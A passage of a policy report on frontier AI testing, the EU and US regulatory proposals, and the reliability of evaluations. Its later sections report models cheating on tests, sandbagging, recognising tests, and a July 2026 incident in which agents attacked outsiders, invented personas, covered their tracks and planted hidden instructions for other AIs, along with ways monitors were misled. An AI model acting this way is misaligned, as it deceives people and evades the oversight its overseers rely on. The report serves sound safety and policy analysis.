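The Act also addresses the objection that a legislature cannot know in advance what access testers will need, because it lets the Commission specify the details for each case. The Commission can request access through a model's programming interface or by other suitable technical means, including source code. Parliament could write a similarly open-ended power, though companies could still argue over particular requests.

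A law can bind a reluctant company. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties, but it is still subject to those duties. In Britain, a company that turns down the institute's request has no further obligation to it.

The EU system also has gaps. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so the Office may start asking questions when millions of people are already using it. The Office could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but the order would not delete the copies people had downloaded. The Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so its definition is narrower than the list of warning signs that British MPs put to the companies.

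The Act is less clear about internal use. According to its preamble, a model may fall outside the rules if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that a model that only helps its own researchers is therefore exempt.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers for four months, which is too short for a disputed case to pass through the courts. The EU has shown that a legislature can write such powers into law, but it is too early to know whether they make models safer or make companies less candid with testers.

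### Three American proposals and Amodei's outline

A power to stop releases would be far more effective in the United States than in Britain, because most of the leading closed models come from American companies. Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing framework, but Congress could still introduce it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

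Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main differences are these:

| Proposal | Access | Limits on release or development | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations | No binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government evaluations | Approval needed before an advanced model's release | Dangerous models |
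| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Dangerous models |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Risky training |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a model, even if testers ran out of time. If a regulator can only block releases, the company can go ahead unless the regulator finds a problem and acts quickly enough. The UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, which could easily be too few to build a case that would survive in court. Requiring approval gives the company a reason to provide what testers need. But a slow or overcautious regulator could keep a useful model from the public, including people who would use it to repair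 software.

The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models even though developers would have no binding standards to meet. The regulator could respond to dangers nobody had predicted, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what could get a model blocked. A company whose model was blocked could argue in court that the decision was arbitrary. The regulator would probably need to publish some criteria of its own before it could use the power with confidence.

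The SAFE AI Act would intervene most directly in the companies. It would put government evaluators inside them and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

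Amodei's outline addresses internal use most directly. He suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give testers months instead of days, while the company can still change course. He also wants mandatory risk assessments but opposes a general pause in development. If White House pressure explains why his own company kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, the episode illustrates why a willing company might still want its duties written into law.

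Other developers have moved in the same direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that the risks of these models are less well understood, and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. Companies have a legitimate reason to ask for such rules, since a developer that delays a launch alone may lose customers to its rivals.

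They may have other reasons too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Large companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers. The objection has less force if the rules cover only a few of the most expensive models, because few small companies build those. It is a better argument against letting the leading developers write the technical standards that everyone else must meet.

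### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

A government that creates these powers must also decide which body should hold them. ControlAI proposes turning the UK institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The AI Office can already both evaluate a model and take action against its developer.

The strongest argument for having one body both test models and regulate them is expertise. Few people can design a cyber range or recognise when a model is behaving differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Two public bodies would compete for those people with each other as well as with the companies. A regulator that had never run the tests might also misread the results, or take much longer than the testers to understand a warning.

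The main argument for two bodies is candour, and American aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, set up a programme for pilots to report unsafe situations, including their own mistakes. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, so NASA, the space agency, has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

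AI companies would get less protection from a similar arrangement. There are tens of thousands of airline pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could often guess which company a report described. A developer would also know that a serious finding might eventually reach the regulator. A rule that treats faults a company voluntarily reports and fixes more leniently than faults it hides would probably encourage more candour than separate offices would.

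Conflicts of interest are another reason to separate the roles. A regulator that has approved a model may be reluctant to admit later that it missed something. American aviation deals with this problem through the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA's decisions. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has a different conflict, because it could lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. Separating the roles would not remove that conflict, but a legal right of access would greatly reduce it.

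The board also shows that a government can separate access from punishment. The board can demand evidence, with a court's help if necessary, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. This suggests that Britain's institute could have a right to see models without becoming a regulator, though British ministers often defend its lack of powers as though it could not. Parliament could give it that right and leave the decision to stop a release to someone else.

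A regulator that received the institute's findings would need to reply within days, because ninety days would be far too long for a model due out in a week. It would also need enough technical staff to question those findings, since it would be making the final decision.

The Commons committee's conclusions fit this division fairly well. It wanted to protect the institute's cooperation with companies, but said that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Britain would still need someone to carry out those decisions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), the Joint Committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the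 whole AI supply chain.

Such a body could receive the institute's findings and decide whether to stop a release. It would also have to deal with biased recruitment software, police facial recognition and sexualised deepfakes, which call for different skills and affect far more organisations. A small specialist unit for frontier models would decide faster, but the few companies it regulated could influence it more easily.

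## The case for leaving most testing to others

Critics of government testing make two arguments that people often confuse. Some oppose any government review of models before release. They expect review to become a licensing requirement that slows useful products, protects the biggest companies and gives politicians some control over what AI systems write. Others want models tested but think non-profits, private assessors or research centres would do it better than a government agency.

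### When a voluntary review becomes a licence

President Trump turned down an earlier version of his June 2026 order on testing. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that one early draft would have made review mandatory. The May draft made review voluntary but reportedly allowed 90 days for it, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The White House withdrew that draft after David Sacks, its AI adviser until March, urged the president to reconsider. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

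The executive order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the White House as saying it was not overseeing all new models, because such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that giving the director of the National Security Agency so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

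Later events gave Londoño's worry some support. Ten days after the White House warned against overreach, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, reported Anthropic's complaint that the government had shown almost none of its evidence, but she did not take sides (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, probably because of a request, not an order, from the White House.

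These cases are good evidence of political pressure, but they don't show that licensing causes it, since the government restricted a product in June without a licensing system. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July and have since revised, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model for that reason in any other way. A company that fears retaliation might be safer with this law than without it, although an official could still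 cite a different reason for restricting its model.

The White House did not explain how oversight would chill speech. Presumably a company waiting for officials to clear its model would have a reason to please them, perhaps by changing how the model answers political questions. That is plausible, but the White House cited no case of testers asking for such changes.

### What is known about delay

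Neither Trump nor Sacks gave a figure for how long reviews have delayed releases or what they have cost, and there is little public data from which to estimate either. The UK institute had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that a voluntary test can fit around a launch date. This is weak evidence about a mandatory review, which could take as long as the law allowed.

The force of Trump's concern about China depends partly on how long a review before release would take. For American customers, a 90-day wait would use up much of the four-to-seven-month lead over Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks, and a 30-day wait would use up much less. But the developer could keep working on its next model during the review, so the delay would hurt its sales more than its technical progress.

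Companies also delay their own work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, longer than the review period in Trump's order.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks mainly objects to who gains from the rules. In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, he told them to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined developers. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers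 to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described the public mood as "a panic".

When Amodei outlined his legislation in November, Sacks added an argument about fixed costs. An audit costs roughly the same however many customers a model has. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks wrote that big laboratories could absorb such costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) went further and argued that big business did not need to capture these rules because it had created them.

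The strength of the fixed-cost argument depends on which companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its most demanding checks for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few startups come near those thresholds. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, warns that a new company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape those checks. Exempting small models is also risky, because anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

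Liability is a serious alternative to approval, and the European Union is strengthening it. Constantin notes that from 9 December the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. But the EU has also given its AI Office enforcement powers. Liability also works only after someone has been hurt, and only if they can trace the harm to a particular model and sue a company able to pay. Victims of a large cyberattack by an anonymous criminal using a downloaded model might not be able to do either.

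### Who else could do the testing

People who want testing done outside government disagree about who should do it. The main options differ in who controls the tester:

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access to the model | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators today | Developer | Varies, often donors | Whatever the developer agrees to | Developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a licensed group | Developer | Legal right to records, staff and systems | Developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
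| Federally funded research centres | Defense Department | Defense Department | Developer volunteers it | NSA director, who cannot delay a release |
| Public tests | Anyone can run them | Congress, through the American centre | Through the developer or the product on sale | Government buyers |

Non-profit evaluators already do some of this work. Hadfield writes that the strongest independent testing comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. They can recruit specialists without following civil service rules, and no minister can tell them what to conclude. But a developer can refuse to work with them again, and they can't force it to fix anything.

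An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, but its donors can have interests too. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Sacks as calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Whether or not that is fair, an evaluator whose findings could hold up a product worth billions should disclose its funding and its staff's connections. Evaluators can largely decide for themselves how much to disclose.

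### Licensed private verifiers

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license such evaluators. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding sources and explain how they plan to assess developers.

Each very large developer would then hire a licensed verifier of its choice and give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could set reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on what it could see.

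At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the developer and the department at the same time, which would make bad news harder to suppress. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

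This scheme mostly avoids the objection about delay, because no launch has to wait for a report. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally. A company could still release a dangerous model between reports, though a verifier that learned an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to say so.

The July bill would have the verifier judge the developer's safety plan and how well it manages risk, but would not require the verifier to test every model itself. Hadfield, who helped devise licensed verification, described the version in an earlier draft as an "independent crash test" of the products, but the July bill is closer to a review of the developer's own testing.

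Hadfield favours licensing private firms instead of just funding the American centre because the necessary tests don't exist yet. She thinks a market would draw investment and talent into inventing them. King adds that verifiers would compete on quality, speed and price.

That competition is also the scheme's weakest point, because a developer choosing its own verifier may prefer a lenient one to a good one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The bill offers some protection by letting the department order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings and revoke its licence. But catastrophes are rare, and a careless verifier could collect fees for years before one exposed its poor work. Having the department assign verifiers would remove the incentive to be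 lenient, but it would also remove some of the competition King wants.

Fathom, the non-profit that promotes the model, sees a different weakness. It wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps without having to wait until a catastrophe is imminent.

Licensed verification is too new to have a record on cost or delay. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Fathom says a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate it. Companies that volunteer and pass would gain evidence they could use in civil lawsuits, which ties verification to the liability that Sacks favours. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of verification and its effect on the state's budget.

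### Federally funded research centres

Private verifiers may also lack access to secret information about threats. The FRONTIER Act's licensing conditions do not mention security clearances, though the Commerce Department could add a clearance requirement. Without clearances, a verifier might not know whether a company had asked its model the right questions about weapons.

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu to address this problem. Liu would use federally funded research and development centres, non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for government departments under long-term contracts. The candidates include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts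 restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reproduces the proposal, which has five steps:

1. The security agencies write the classified tests and set the threshold, as they do under Trump's order.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns a research centre, and the developer gives that centre access.
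3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. The centre reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it or gives an undetermined result.
5. The NSA director decides whether to designate the model, using the centre's report.

Liu borrows this division from FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors check each service, and officials decide whether to accept the risk. An NSA director who disagreed with a centre would at least have to contradict a written record.

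The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for the tests, and Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which would put more distance between the testers and the NSA.

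Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for about 15 to 30 evaluations annually. In later years, that is roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation. These are planning estimates, and the Defense Department would have to produce firm ones. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time but doesn't estimate how much.

The case against giving the work to the American centre at NIST is less convincing. Liu argues that the centre has too little money to test models at the required speed and isn't a national security body. But even the low estimate of running costs is twice the centre's $10 million budget, so Congress could solve much of the problem by giving the centre the same money. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to King. The centre's agreements with developers already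 allow testing in classified environments.

### Public tests

Even when testers have security clearances, nobody else can check their results. Tech Policy Press points out that even some developers may not know what the NSA's benchmark measures, and that Trump's order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes that the American centre publish a set of standard tests alongside the secret ones. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, says the effort should have placed evaluation teams inside the leading laboratories, though it had neither the money nor the access to do so.

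Taylor would keep the government in charge of the tests but let outsiders repeat them. Engineers working with the developers would build the tests, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. Federal agencies would then ask sellers for evidence of what they had checked, how they had checked it and how uncertain the results were. NIST has run a similar programme for encryption products since 1995, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy encryption.

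Taylor prefers this to the standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which the leading laboratories would fund and which would be modelled on the one American brokers use to regulate themselves. He objects that such a body would put the measurement "inside the institutions being measured".

One objection to public tests is that they show an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust them because experts could examine them openly. But a published encryption method stays secure because each user keeps a secret key, and a list of dangerous biology questions has no such safeguard. Developers can also train on public tests. It therefore seems unwise for the centre to publish its biodefence questions, though it could still publish its methods and error rates.

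Enforcing the tests through government purchasing would avoid the need for a licence but would still be subject to political pressure. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells agencies to buy models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". The Federation of American Scientists warned that officials could easily misuse such a vague standard. A published technical test would be harder to misuse, provided agencies did not add their own political conditions.

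## How far test results can be relied on, and the dangers of testing

A government that acts on test results needs to know how wrong they could be. A model that has taken over a simulated network can do at least that much, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats demonstrated abilities as a lower bound. Failures are harder to interpret, because the same model might have succeeded with more time or a clearer task.

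Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on evidence from Anthropic, METR judged the model roughly in line with earlier progress.

### Too small a computing budget

A low limit on tokens makes a model look safer than it is. AISI measured this effect by running frontier models at a range of token budgets. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. At the limit of 2.5 million that AISI uses for comparisons over time, testers would have recorded all of these as failures.

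The effect on time horizons was larger. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The second figure is rough, since the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. AISI's estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months was based on the lower budget. If the trend were 60% steeper over the whole period, the doubling time would be nearer three months.

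Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses roughly thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a serious cyberattack is a long task. No model finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Extra computing power doesn't help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most on tasks where they can check their own work, for example by running code.

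AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones. Lack of time before a release may be a bigger obstacle than lack of money. No test budget can fully show what an attacker could do with a model, because a hostile state could spend far more on an attack than any institute spends on a test.

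### Cheating

A model can also get a higher score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if the model goes outside a task's scope, or breaks its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. On 21 July 2026 the institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat.

The study covered five models, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) puts the number of runs at 475 per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Those rates work out at about 67 and 37 runs. They are minimum figures, because AISI used another language model to detect cheating and it may have missed some.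 Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's capability, and AISI thinks a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

Some models searched the internet for answers or probed the test software for the solution. Others attacked machines that were not targets, including the ones they were running on.

Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

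Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than the test has shown it to be. Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, because real attackers follow no rules. A model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some real skill, though not the skill the testers meant to measure.

The main remedy is to read the transcript, the log of everything an agent wrote and did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. According to NIST, the American centre also found cheating in its own agent tests and built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for it. Checking takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to keep pace with releases may leave too little for it. Larger budgets also produce longer transcripts to check.

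### Badly specified tasks

Mistakes in a task can make a score too high or too low. The router error in Zero Energy probably made the models look more dangerous than they were. An impossible task makes models look less dangerous than they are, because every model fails it.

An accidental misconfiguration once made one of AISI's cyber tasks impossible to solve. The model being tested kept going and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

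Technical limits can also hide what a model would have done. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AISI watched for unauthorised attacks. In 153 of 200 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 filled its working memory of one million tokens before the test ended. It attacked in 8% of runs, and the researchers think it might have done so more often in longer runs.

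AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works. Having a person solve every task first would catch most impossible ones, but that is expensive for the longest ranges.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. It may look more dangerous than it is because it attacks more freely when it thinks the network is simulated, or safer than it is because it behaves better than usual when it thinks its conduct is being judged.

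Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the kind that GPT-6 Astra faced before its release. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what reason it usually gave in its reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
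| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than it looks. The model did not attack mostly because it predicted that an attack would be difficult, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might do so.

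GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be higher than it would be on a real network. The model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. However, its instructions still prohibited the attacks.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models may instead understate how often they misbehave. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs whether its conduct was being tested, while the later models did so much more often. They may have learned to behave better, or only to recognise this sort of test. The institute could not tell which, and it disagrees with Anthropic about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

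A model could also fail a test of ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute has compared ten methods of detecting it. For tests of conduct, evaluators read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, question it afterwards and try to make their simulations more realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise them not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. OpenAI has found that models also said this in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

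### The incident of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet, and the filters that normally block cyber misuse were off.

Staff later identified 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute noted that the overwhelming majority of runs had gone as intended. That is true of the whole exercise, but Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

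Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

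None of the serious attempts succeeded, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute admitted that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that stopping them had depended on people being vigilant.

The agents had not broken out of the sandbox, since AISI had given them the internet connection. It named four main causes:

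- Mythos 5 kept looking for a way to complete its task, and some of the routes it found involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules.
- AISI had left internet access open without building a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to avoid deceiving people.

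The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions. The third cause seems to be the institute's most serious failure. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and said it had not reconsidered that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

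Similar incidents caused by companies' own tests came to light that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems after a misconfigured test connected the models to the internet. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents.

### The reforms and the inquiry

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. By 1 October it had made all three, with help from the NCSC, and could restart most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Cyber tests used to have internet access as standard, but staff now have to justify it for each test. Monitors watch the agents so that testers can block an action as it happens. The institute also redesigned its tests on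 the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also describes a search of old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

AISI then investigated whether an honest mistake explained Mythos 5's attack. In the original test, the model had described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment just before the attack in a simulation. They edited the summary that the model was using to keep track of its work to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. In some runs they let the model carry on working, and in others they asked it about the situation.

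After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions, whose facts should have led it to stop. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, which reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often took this as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, though many human programmers keep such files. All the faulty arguments the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they had no access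 to Anthropic's training data, so their evidence for the cause is indirect.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

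Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, the same day as the institute's findings. METR had not yet published its independent review. The institute was settling the review's scope with METR in August and was sharing the transcripts by the time of the October report. Until METR reports, the detailed accounts come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model.

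### Realism and risk

AISI opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Closing it makes a test safer but less realistic, and a model that detects this may behave differently than it would outside the test. Larger token budgets involve a similar trade-off, because they show a model's abilities more accurately but also give it more time to do things it was not meant to do.

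The later simulations reproduced the behaviour in 60% of Mythos 5's runs, so a harmless test could have revealed the danger. However, AISI designed those simulations after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. Simulations seem the better choice for known dangers, while a limited internet connection with live monitoring may still be needed to discover new ones. Unlike technical limits on what an agent can reach, monitoring can be misled by the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

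People who think an institute should be a scientific adviser rather than a regulator can point to how openly this one dealt with its mistake. It published a report a week after the alert, and it and Anthropic let small groups of researchers from both organisations read the unredacted transcripts. A company facing a regulator might have been more guarded. But the institute was investigating its own accident, and it chose the outside reviewer itself.

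People who want security agencies in charge see the incident as evidence that dangerous software should be tested by those who do such work routinely. The NCSC's part in the repairs supports their view, as does the American agencies' October advice to give AI agents only the access they need. The drawback is secrecy, because an accident in a classified test might never become public, and other testers could then repeat it.

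The cheating study somewhat strengthens the case for legal powers, because it shows that an institute can have a model and still lack material it needs. The institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of part of its analysis. A statutory right of access could cover that material. But a regulator that blocked a release would have to defend its evidence in court, where the developer's lawyers would surely point out that one estimate changed sevenfold with the token budget. Any duty to report incidents should also cover public testers.

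Private testers face the same danger as the government, since all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built. That weakens any argument for leaving testing to others because the government has been no safer than the companies. METR's review supports that position better, because an independent body can judge both public institutes and companies. But METR still depends on AISI and Anthropic to share the evidence.

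## Which limits should be non-negotiable, and how to write one that can be tested

Several governments and companies want to fix some limits on AI in advance, so that nobody can bargain over them when a valuable product is ready to launch. Campaigners call these limits red lines. Many proposed red lines are principles, such as keeping humans in control, and a tester can't check a principle until someone has said what to measure. Test results can also be badly wrong, so a rule that depends on one needs careful drafting.

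### Banned uses, capability thresholds and reserved decisions

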